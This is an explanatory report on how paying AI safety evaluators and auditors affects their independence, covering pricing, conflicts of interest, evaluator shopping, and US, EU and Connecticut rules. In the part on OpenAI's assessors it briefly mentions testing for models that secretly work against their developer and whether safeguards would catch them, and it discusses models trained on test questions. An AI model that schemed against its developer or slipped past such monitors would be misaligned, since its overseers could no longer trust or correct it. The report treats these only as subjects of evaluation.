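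Under the ordinary system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors also tended to report figures just below the limit, perhaps because these looked less suspicious than very low ones.

The new system made false passes about 80% less common, but 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 14% of re-checks.

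Plants whose auditors were more honest also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than other plants', mainly because of lower water pollution. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

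Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants in the new system. The improvement therefore wasn't simply due to the researchers finding more honest firms.

Audit fees under the ordinary system were probably too low to pay for a real audit. Duflo and colleagues estimate that auditing a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, but auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. Many auditors were presumably skipping measurements, so the market price did not reflect the cost of honest work. The new system paid auditors 21,000 rupees more on average, which was less than the roughly 26,000 rupees it would have cost an auditor who had been taking no samples to take all the required ones.

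The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from each part of the new system. Plants received random assignment, central payment, a higher fixed fee and re-checks all at once, and the bonuses came a year later. Reported pollution jumped at the new system's plants when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonuses.

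Duflo and colleagues argue that random assignment, re-checks and a fee that covers the cost of an audit support one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a side payment from the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with re-checks. And if the fee did not cover the cost of an audit, auditors would have a reason to skip measurements even if they were randomly assigned.

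The Gujarat study cautions that its results may not apply to other industries. Re-checking an AI evaluation would be harder than re-checking a plant audit, since the second team would need the same access to the same version of the model. Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity, so an honest report had consequences for the plant.

### Large clients in financial auditing

Evidence from company accounts is more mixed. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) studied the five largest American accounting firms of the time. Every client accounted for less than 0.2% of a firm's business, measured by clients' sales, but the average client accounted for about 8% of the business of the local office that audited it. If dependence made auditors lenient, local offices should have been more lenient with their largest clients.

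In a sample of 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, auditors warned that 224 might not survive the next year. Clients that were large relative to the auditor's local office were more likely to receive this warning, the opposite of what would be expected if dependence on fees made auditors lenient. In a broader sample, auditors also gave large clients less freedom in the accounting estimates that managers can use to make profits look better.

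Reynolds and Francis think that auditors were protecting their reputations and trying to avoid lawsuits. A claim for a 10% fall in General Motors' market value would have exceeded the yearly revenue of any of the five firms. If they are right, the possible loss from a dishonest report grew faster with the client's size than the profit from keeping the client.

The study has important limits. It used clients' sales as a substitute for their fees. It also compared large clients with small ones on the assumption that auditors treated small clients objectively, so it would not reveal leniency toward all clients. Francis held a university chair named after KPMG, one of the five firms, when he sent the paper to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which was considering restrictions on auditors' consulting work. This connection doesn't make the results wrong, but readers of an AI evaluation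 would want to know about a similar one.

The evidence on smaller firms is less reassuring. Their audits seem to be worse when they have close financial ties to clients, and a greater threat of lawsuits seems to help them resist pressure. There is also some evidence that audits are worse when the auditor won the client with a below-cost bid. Most AI evaluators are more like these smaller firms, since they have few clients and no established history of lawsuits over lenient reports.

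### Access as leverage

Developers can pressure evaluators even without paying them. Brundage and colleagues argue that evaluators need good relations with developers to get access to future models, so they may avoid findings or disclosures that could put this access at risk. Banning payment that depends on the result does not solve the problem, because an evaluator may still believe that the result will affect whether it gets its next job or access to the next model.

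METR takes no money from developers, but according to NPR, it disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that some people involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with AI companies' staff.

Losing access to developers' models can also cost an evaluator money indirectly. Suppose an evaluator raises $3 million a year from donors, who give $1 million of it because the evaluator can test models before release. If developers withdrew that access, the evaluator could lose a third of its income, even though its accounts would show no revenue from developers.

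An evaluator under this pressure could choose a narrower question, agree that an awkward finding was out of scope, or accept too little time, all without falsifying anything. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the shortfall.

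Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a non-profit, told NPR that developers have "all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. SecureBio's experience is consistent with his account, but it doesn't show that SecureBio softened its findings. The more direct problem is that four days of testing may miss a danger that 20 days would have found.

Evaluators also rely on developers' staff for information. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to evaluators.

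### FrontierMath and one funder's terms

A single funder can control much of an evaluation without changing any result. For example, Epoch AI wrote the mathematics test FrontierMath for OpenAI, which owned the test and could see most of it. OpenAI could publish its models' scores on the test, while its competitors did not have the same access to the questions.

Epoch AI did not publicly disclose OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath test until December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model and the model's score on the test. Readers who saw the test before then could not take the funding into account. Epoch AI later said that its agreement with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure, and that it should have negotiated harder to be open with the mathematicians who wrote the questions.

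This evidence shows that one funder influenced ownership, access and the timing of disclosure, but not that OpenAI trained a model on the questions or that Epoch AI reported a false score.

The evidence about safety evaluations is similar. There are documented cases of developers limiting evaluators' time and of contracts that require a developer's approval before publication. The claim that evaluators also soften their conclusions is inferred from their incentives. There seems to be no public case of an AI evaluator changing a finding to keep a client or access to models, but this is weak reassurance because outsiders can rarely detect such a change. The researchers in Gujarat could measure the false reports only because they sent a second team to take the same readings.

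### Testing the 10% and 15% limits

An evaluator that earned all its income in equal parts from the six companies that signed the White House accord would get 16.7% from each, which exceeds both the 15% and 10% limits that financial auditors use. If each company paid $500,000, the evaluator would need at least $333,000 of other income to reduce each company's share to 15%, and $2 million to reduce it to 10%.

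More thorough audits make the limits harder to meet. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at the lowest of their four levels of assurance might cost $300,000 to $600,000. One at the second level might cost $1 million or more, and audits at the top two could cost several million dollars a year. The table shows the total yearly income an evaluator would need for one such contract to stay within each limit.

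| Contract | Income needed for 15% | Income needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $450,000 (lowest level) | $3 million | $4.5 million |
| $1 million (second level) | $6.7 million | $10 million |
| $3 million a year (higher levels) | $20 million | $30 million |

A specialist evaluator with 20 staff would struggle to reach the figures in the bottom row. A strict limit could therefore reserve the most demanding audits for big consulting firms, which may have less expertise in AI and more business with developers.

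Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI evaluators may need a higher threshold for the share of income from one client, or could reduce their dependence by working for other kinds of clients. A higher threshold is easier to meet, but an evaluator that gets 25% of its income from one developer still has a lot to lose. Other work helps only if it does not create a new conflict of interest. If an evaluator also sells consulting services to the developer it tests, its income rises, but so does its dependence on that developer.

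The limits also miss some kinds of dependence. Anthropic is presumably a small client for Accenture as a whole, but it could be the main client of the Accenture team that evaluates it. Reynolds and Francis describe a rule of thumb Australian auditors had for this, which applied the 15% limit to each office instead of the whole firm. Free credits and early access may not count as fees, so METR could pass a revenue test easily despite the pressure it has disclosed.

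The Gujarat experiment suggests that limiting each client's share of an auditor's income does little to prevent lenient reports when all the clients want them. An audit team there could take on 15 plants a year. If all of them paid the same, each would provide less than 7% of the team's audit income, well within both limits. Auditors could still have good reason to be lenient, because a strict report might discourage other plants, as well as the one being audited, from hiring them.

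For now, publishing each client's share of an evaluator's income would probably be more useful than banning contracts above a fixed limit. Readers could then treat a report differently if the developer provided half of the evaluator's income, and small evaluators could still take the work.

### When the government is the payer

Government money can reduce an evaluator's dependence on developers, but a government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed might prefer mild findings about them and alarming ones about foreign competitors. Budgets and political appointments can also change faster than an evaluator can find another client.

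CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has been through several such changes. On the first day of the Trump administration in 2025, the White House's personnel office suggested that agencies consider dismissing recently hired staff. Almost all employees of CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, were recent hires, according to Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*. The dismissals did not happen, but they could have closed the institute even if no one had objected to its findings.

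In 2026 the new director of the US centre for AI safety lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

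Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. There is fairly strong evidence of political influence over the centre's position, but no public evidence that anyone changed a test result.

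Political views can also affect which outside evaluators get work. Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials had distrusted many of the best-qualified evaluators because of their ideological leanings. The officials were mainly concerned about ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, formerly the president's chief adviser on AI, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". The White House accord of September 2026 endorsed outside evaluators, so this distrust evidently did not amount to a permanent ban.

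Some of the officials' concerns were about independence from developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some in the White House considered evaluators too close to the companies. A lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation had finished. Officials can reasonably ask about such ties, and an evaluator can respond by disclosing them or changing who does the work. A general suspicion of its staff's beliefs is much harder to address, except by avoiding subjects or conclusions that officials dislike.

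The form of a government contract can increase this pressure. Because NIST decides which orders to place under its agreements for chemical and biological tests, it could stop ordering from an evaluator such as SecureBio without cancelling the agreement or giving a public reason. A contract with a guaranteed minimum would reduce this risk for the evaluator.

### What can keep reports honest

Concern for reputation can reduce a dominant payer's influence if future customers, donors or governments care about accuracy and can find out when a report was wrong. Errors are hard to discover because a dangerous model may never cause a visible accident, and if it does, people may blame bad luck or misuse. In the earlier example, raising the chance of exposure from 10% to 30% would raise the average cost of a softened report to $600,000, more than the $500,000 of profit at stake. Re-checks by a second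 evaluator could have that effect if developers gave that evaluator enough access.

The right to publish makes it harder for a developer to hide an honest finding. It also lets evaluators describe the conditions of their work, as SecureBio did when it disclosed how little time it had. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators define their questions, measures and standards for success before they see the results. They also want the final record to include the company's objections and the evaluator's replies. An evaluator that changed its conclusion under pressure would then have to explain the change. But an evaluator with the right to publish may still hold back because it wants access to the next model.

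An evaluator with several sources of income can more easily survive losing a client. Donations help most if they don't depend on the evaluator having access to unreleased models. In the earlier example, the evaluator with $3 million of donations would be safer if its donors promised to keep paying for a year after a developer cut it off. A mix of developers, donors and governments also helps because they are less likely than three developers to want the same result.

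Keeping test questions secret protects against a different problem, developers preparing their models for the test. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to look at, keep or train on evaluators' questions without permission. They also suggest adding "canary" data, distinctive material that could later reveal whether a model was trained on the test.

A held-back set like FrontierMath's can provide a similar check. Suppose a model scores 40% on the questions its developer could see in full and 20% on 50 equally difficult ones that Epoch AI held back. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for a gap that large. But with only 50 questions, chance could easily produce a gap of five percentage points, so a small set would reveal only a large advantage. An evaluator could also still describe a bad score too kindly, even if the questions were secret.

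## What do current laws and contracts say about payment?

Lawmakers have started to require outside audits of AI developers but have written very little about paying for them. The usual rule bans fees that depend on the audit's result. Most of the texts let the developer choose its own auditor, and none specifies how much the developer should pay.

### Illinois

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, a developer must hire an auditor every year if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, such as publishing a plan for managing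 catastrophic risks and following it.

Under the engrossed text (the version the first chamber approved) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the audit's results.

The word "may" allows for other payers. An evaluator such as METR, which does not accept money from developers, could apparently do the audit with its donors' money if the developer agreed to hire it.

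The law does not define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer presumably counts, but hoping to be hired again next year presumably doesn't, since that would rule out repeat audits. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic is a less clear case, and a court might have to decide whether a firm with such a partnership could audit its partner. The auditor's report must describe any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, and the developer must publish the report with redactions, so readers should learn of some doubtful cases.

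The ban on contingent fees clearly rules out a $50,000 bonus for a clean report. Its effect is less clear when auditors find a problem and need three more weeks to investigate it. At the rates in the earlier cost example, four researchers with overhead cost $42,000 a week, so the extra work would cost $126,000. An hourly contract should be legal, because the fee depends on the hours worked and not on the verdict. Under a fixed fee, the auditor would bear the extra cost and so have a reason to stop investigating.

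The ban also does not cover next year's contract. The developer chooses an auditor every year and can replace one that wrote a harsh report, as long as it pays the agreed fee for that audit.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a similar duty in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. The bill's July 2026 text copies the Illinois payment terms almost word for word. It would apply them to developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

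The bill adds a further requirement for the biggest developers, those with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate and report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

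The ban on contingent fees is in the section on compliance audits, and the section on IVOs has no equivalent. The bill requires the Commerce Department to write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest. These must require IVOs to report their funding sources and revenue, and an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence. The department can decide whether to allow IVOs to charge contingent fees, though it would be odd to allow them given these requirements.

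The department would also have to define independence from the industry for an organisation whose customers are all AI developers. The bill does not limit the share of an IVO's income that can come from one client.

Two other provisions could change the price considerably. The first protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. In the earlier example, the risk of a lawsuit added $200,000 to an evaluator's minimum price. Removing that risk lowers the fee by $150,000 if the evaluator's bargaining share is a quarter, so the developer gets most of the saving. The protection also gives evaluators one less reason to be careful, although an IVO could still lose its licence if it missed serious weaknesses in a model it had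 verified.

The second is the penalty for not having an IVO, up to $1 million a day. The duty to have one would begin a year after the department licensed the first IVO with room for a client. If that IVO were still the only one, several developers would have to buy from it, and a developer 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. The IVO could then charge far more than its costs, since the bill does not limit its fees.

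The department could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier one, similar to the re-checks in Gujarat. The bill does not specify who would pay when the department gives this order directly to an IVO. Developers would pay the government a registration fee meant to cover the cost of the registry.

Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the IVO market, including the number of IVOs, their capacity, barriers to entry and threats to their independence. The GAO could include fees as another factor affecting competition, but the bill does not require it to, so Congress might learn that IVOs are scarce without learning what they charge.

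The clearest change in the revised bill is that it would not override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own audit duties on developers for catastrophic risks, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the Illinois law among the laws this would affect. Under the revised bill, Illinois could keep its audit, but developers might not need two, because the Illinois law lets them comply through a federal law if state officials have found that law's audit requirements at least substantially equivalent. Congress had passed neither version by early December 2026.

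### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut will try IVOs on a smaller scale. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the state's consumer protection department will approve up to five for a pilot from October 2027 to March 2031. This pilot replaces an earlier version, according to the legislature's staff analysis (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

Applicants must describe their policies for avoiding conflicts of interest. The act does not specify who pays them, how much, or whether payment can depend on the result. The department must run the pilot "within available appropriations", which suggests that the state does not plan to pay for much testing. Developers that want their models verified will presumably pay for it.

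The pilot is voluntary for developers, so the price depends on what verification is worth to them. Its main legal benefit is in private lawsuits over injuries or property damage, where a developer could use the verification as evidence if the IVO had checked for the harm in question. The evidence creates no presumption in the developer's favour and cannot be used against the state's attorney general. A developer that expected to save $300,000 in damages would pay no more than that for this benefit, however much the IVO's work cost.

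A limit of five IVOs might give each some power over its fee, but the scheme is voluntary and could equally end up with five sellers and hardly any buyers. The state university institute that will evaluate the pilot may consider how much of the industry took part, but the act's suggested criteria do not include fees.

### The European Union

European rules provide for both kinds of buyer. Under the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk agree to have qualified independent evaluators test those models. A developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early and found no suitable evaluator. One example of such a search in the code is a public call lasting 20 business days.

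Under that exception, an evaluator may be "unavailable" only because the fee offered is too low. If a developer advertises a $150,000 contract for work that costs $388,800, it may well receive no suitable applications. Requiring developers to publish the fee they offered would make it harder to avoid the code in this way.

Under the code, developers should also give some outside evaluators free access to models already on the market. This non-cash support does not cover salaries, so an evaluator still needs money from another source.

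Article 92 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf, and to require the developer to provide access. This is an important exception to the pattern in which only the developer can grant access. The developer does not choose the experts, who work for the Commission and so have less reason to please the developer. The article leaves the details of their selection and involvement to later rules.

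The Commission can use this power only for certain purposes, such as checking compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient. The power therefore supplements the evaluations that developers buy, and its budget is limited (€9.08 million in the tender described earlier).

### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 contains even less about payment. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

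National Law Review points out that the accord does not define "independent auditor", require companies to publish audit results or give the government a role in choosing auditors. A company could pay its auditor a bonus for a good report without breaking the accord, though that auditor would not really be independent in the ordinary sense.

On 3 December, the administration and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed that each company will hire an external auditor by 31 December, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

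The shared deadline should push up fees for the scarcest specialists, but a company only has to hire someone by then. It could sign a small contract with a general consulting firm in December and decide later how much auditing to buy. The accord has no penalties, so the main reason to pay extra for a late signature is probably to avoid embarrassment.

Two of the six companies had named outside assessors before the dates were set. Anthropic was already working with Accenture and METR, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX seem not to have announced their auditors by early December.

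### OpenAI's terms and the evaluators' own standard

OpenAI's four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The company announced the agreements on 16 November 2026 and linked them to its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will study the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Apollo Research will look for models that secretly work against their developer, and test whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

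Goodfire's work is closer to ordinary technical help. Goodfire will analyse models during training to find and fix unwanted behaviour, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. OpenAI might reasonably pay for this as it would for any engineering service, but the fee would be a poor guide to the price of an independent audit.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has sections on disclosing conflicts of interest, cool-off periods, publication and settling disputes, but none on fees. OpenAI's earlier policy was to offer outside testers funding or subsidised computing without tying it to favourable results. At least in METR's case, OpenAI presumably pays no cash fee.

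Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. A team of four at the rates used earlier would cost about $730,000 for that time, not including computing costs. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI is paying or whether Apollo is covering part of the cost from other income.

OpenAI has kept considerable control over the work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the company can often approve individual members of the assessors' teams. It can also withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons such as security, and choose which employees Apollo speaks to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but these details come largely from the announcements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the four assessors credible and their investigations valuable, but says the agreements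 fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

A developer that withheld the most revealing documents could pay Apollo generously and still get a weak assessment. A ban on contingent fees does not prevent this, because the developer sets these limits before anyone knows the result.

Evaluators have responded with a standard, AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum. Its guidance on how long evaluations need could affect pay more than a rule about the form of the fee. Four researchers with overhead would cost $168,000 for the 20 business days that AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs, compared with $33,600 for the four days that SecureBio got with OpenAI's Astra model. A developer that accepts the longer period has to pay for the extra work or find an evaluator whose donors will pay for it. AEF-1 is voluntary, though, so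 a developer in a hurry can refuse the longer period.

### How the rules compare

The table covers the laws, the accord and OpenAI's terms. "Not stated" means that the text leaves the matter to the parties.

| Rule | Who selects | Who pays | Contingent fees banned? | Revenue dependence capped? | Fees disclosed? | Amount regulated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer may pay | Yes | No | No, but the report covers conflicts of interest | No |
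| FRONTIER Act, audits (July text) | Developer | Developer may pay | Yes | No | No, but the report covers conflicts of interest | No |
| FRONTIER Act, IVOs (July text) | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Not stated, presumably developer | Left to regulations | No | IVO reports its funding and revenue under the regulations | No |
| Connecticut pilot | Developer, from up to five IVOs | Not stated, presumably developer | Not stated | No | No | No |
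| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Not stated, presumably developer | Not stated | No percentage limit | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Commission | Presumably Commission | Left to later rules | Left to later rules | Left to later rules | Left to later rules |
| White House accord | Developer | Not stated, presumably developer | Not stated | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's terms | OpenAI | OpenAI, in money or computing, if the assessor accepts it | Yes, by company policy | Not stated | No | No |

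No rule in the table sets a minimum or maximum fee, or a method for calculating one. The procurement rules discussed earlier regulate prices only when a government is the buyer. An audit that a developer buys because Illinois requires it is still a private purchase, so the developer and the auditor can agree on any price.

The lack of a minimum is the more serious gap. Suppose a developer would value a voluntary Illinois audit at $200,000 and expects a $1 million fine for skipping a required one. It would then pay up to $1.2 million for the required audit. A careful auditor needs at least $450,000, the middle of the range that Brundage and colleagues give for the least demanding kind of audit. If the auditor can bargain for a quarter of the $750,000 difference, the fee is $637,500.

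Suppose a less careful auditor would do the job for as little as $250,000, and the developer expects the state to accept either auditor's report. The developer hires the less careful auditor for about $300,000, saving $337,500 while still obeying the ban on contingent fees. Something similar happened in Gujarat, where the price of a report fell well below the cost of an honest audit.

Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated competence and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which should exclude the cheapest work. But auditors of advanced AI have few settled standards to follow, so the state may find it hard to prove that a particular audit was inadequate. The state's fines also limit how much the law can raise the maximum price a developer would pay for an audit. They are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according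 to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Brundage and colleagues expect the most demanding audits to cost several million dollars a year, so a developer that cared only about avoiding a first fine would not buy one.

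## Would more competition among evaluators or buyers help?

More evaluators tend to lower the price of an evaluation, and more buyers tend to raise it. In the earlier bargaining examples, a rival evaluator cut one fee from $600,000 to $350,000, while a second developer's offer raised another from $450,000 to $825,000. The effect on quality is harder to predict. New evaluators may bring untried methods, but each one also gives developers another chance of a flattering report as long as developers choose who tests their models.

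### Shopping for a clean report

Evaluator shopping can work even if no one lies. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and each honest evaluator has a 20% chance of missing it. A developer that publishes only its most favourable report benefits from every extra evaluation, because each is another chance to get a report that misses the flaw. If the developer had to publish every report, extra evaluations would make the flaw much harder to hide.

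| Evaluations bought | Chance that at least one report is clean | Chance that every report is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% |

These figures assume that the evaluators' mistakes are unrelated. Evaluators that all run the same tests tend to miss the same flaws, so a second evaluation adds little. New methods make extra evaluations more informative if readers see every report, but they also make it easier for the buyer to shop for a favorable report if readers see only one.

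Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, have a similar problem because the borrowers usually pay them. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a company selling an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. An agency sets its fee, studies the investment and shows the company the rating it proposes. The company pays only if it wants that rating published. Some investors see through this arrangement, while others take published ratings at face value. If a highly rated investment later defaults, the agency's reputation suffers.

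A second rating agency should give investors more information, but it also lets the company buy only the better rating. Bolton and colleagues find that, under a broad range of assumptions, investors' money is better allocated with one agency than with two. Agencies in their model also inflate ratings more for their most important customers. In a related model by Skreta and Veldkamp, companies can exploit trusting investors by shopping among imprecise ratings, even when agencies report truthfully.

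Bolton and colleagues show that making companies pay rating agencies in advance, whatever the rating, removes the agencies' incentive to inflate it. This does not stop companies from shopping for a better rating, so Bolton and colleagues also want agencies to disclose every rating a company requests. The Illinois ban on contingent fees resembles the advance-payment rule. By itself, the ban would not stop a developer from commissioning a private review, disliking the result and hiring someone else for the official audit.

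Shopping for a favorable AI evaluation would cost more than shopping for a favorable rating, because an evaluator would presumably charge for its weeks of work even if nobody published the report. At the earlier cost-based price of $388,800, three evaluations would cost about $1.17 million. A developer could spend less by hiring only the evaluator whose past reports were mildest, and a rule requiring developers to publish every report would not prevent that.

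### What happened when Fitch grew

For many years two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominated credit ratings. Then a third, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew more in some industries than in others, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses that variation to study how the older agencies responded.

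S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger share. The rise was modest, at about one step for one bond in 17 when Fitch's share rose by one standard deviation. The ratings also became much worse at predicting defaults. In one calculation, with Fitch's share at the 25th percentile, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as investment grade. With Fitch's share at the 75th percentile, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

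Becker and Milbourn think these results arose because competition reduced the future profits an agency could earn from a good reputation, which gave it less reason to protect that reputation. Ratings shopping by issuers probably does not explain the results, because S&P and Moody's rate almost every American corporate bond whether or not the issuer pays.

The same could happen to evaluators. In the earlier example, an evaluator with $10 million of other business could gain $500,000 by softening a report but would lose $1 million on average. If new rivals cut its other business to $4 million, the expected loss would fall to $400,000 and softening the report would be profitable. The $500,000 gain might hardly change, since a rival would still have to learn the developer's systems.

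Economists dispute the Fitch result. In *A Reexamination of the Effect of Fitch's Market Share on Credit Ratings*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had also tried to rule out such differences, so the disagreement is partly about statistical method. Even if Fitch's share had no effect on the level of ratings, that would not by itself explain why ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

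The evidence from government credit ratings is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* reports that S&P's and Moody's ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after DBRS, a newer agency, gained share. DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient. Stricter regulation made agencies less likely to inflate ratings to win business.

Competition seems to work better among stock analysts. Becker and Milbourn point out that investors pay indirectly for the analysts' advice they use, and soon learn whether a short-term forecast was right. AI evaluators are more like rating agencies in both respects. The company under test often pays, and years may pass before anyone discovers that a clean report was wrong.

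### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has created a market much like the one Illinois is planning. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year, and they choose the auditor themselves.

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the Digital Services Act, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Two smaller firms, FTI Consulting and Holistic AI, audited X and Wikipedia respectively. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* notes that many of the large firms already had relationships with the platforms. Forvis Mazars, a competitor with an obvious commercial interest, had asked the European Commission to monitor the market in case it became as concentrated as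 financial auditing, which was a reasonable worry.

The platforms' audit fees seem to be secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the few buyers held prices down or the few auditors pushed them up. The €58.2 million reported by Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission gathered €58m in fees for supervising digital platforms*, is what the Commission charged for its own supervision, not for the audits.

There is more evidence about quality. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY had agreed with Meta not to give opinions on what the law means. EY therefore judged Facebook largely against the law's wording and Meta's own definitions, such as 72 hours for a "timely" response. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) also found significant problems in how auditors had checked the 19 services' transparency practices. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms and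 found that auditors had passed all of them on a rule about influencers' advertising, although they interpreted the rule differently and some checked compliance more carefully than others.

FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on a platform's duties to manage risk. The platform, X, refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties and hired BDO for the following year's audit. BDO followed an industry group's guidance and gave no opinion on matters the Commission was already investigating. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found no negative opinion on any individual duty in X's second audit, though the overall opinion was still negative because of the number of investigations.

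This looks like evaluator shopping, but X may also have improved its compliance, and a company can have other reasons for changing auditors. Albert found that 17 of the 19 services kept their auditor, including Wikipedia, whose share of negative opinions rose from zero in the first year to the highest of any platform in the second. A small auditor can evidently give a harsh report to a client that has just rehired it. But Wikipedia belongs to a non-profit, which may mind such a report less than a commercial platform would.

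### Competing verifiers with a licence to lose

Supporters of licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) believe competition can work if the government decides who may compete. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI, in which the government would set goals and license private regulators, and developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a similar system called "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit that takes no corporate donations, turned Ball's idea into model legislation.

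Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) mainly argue that officials understand advanced AI less well than the companies building it, and that detailed rules soon go out of date. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects the FRONTIER Act's licensing system to attract former AI engineers, insurance specialists and experts from public safety institutes. Each IVO would build a track record. Fathom wants IVOs to compete by improving their methods, and wants the government to revoke the licence of any whose work fails in practice.

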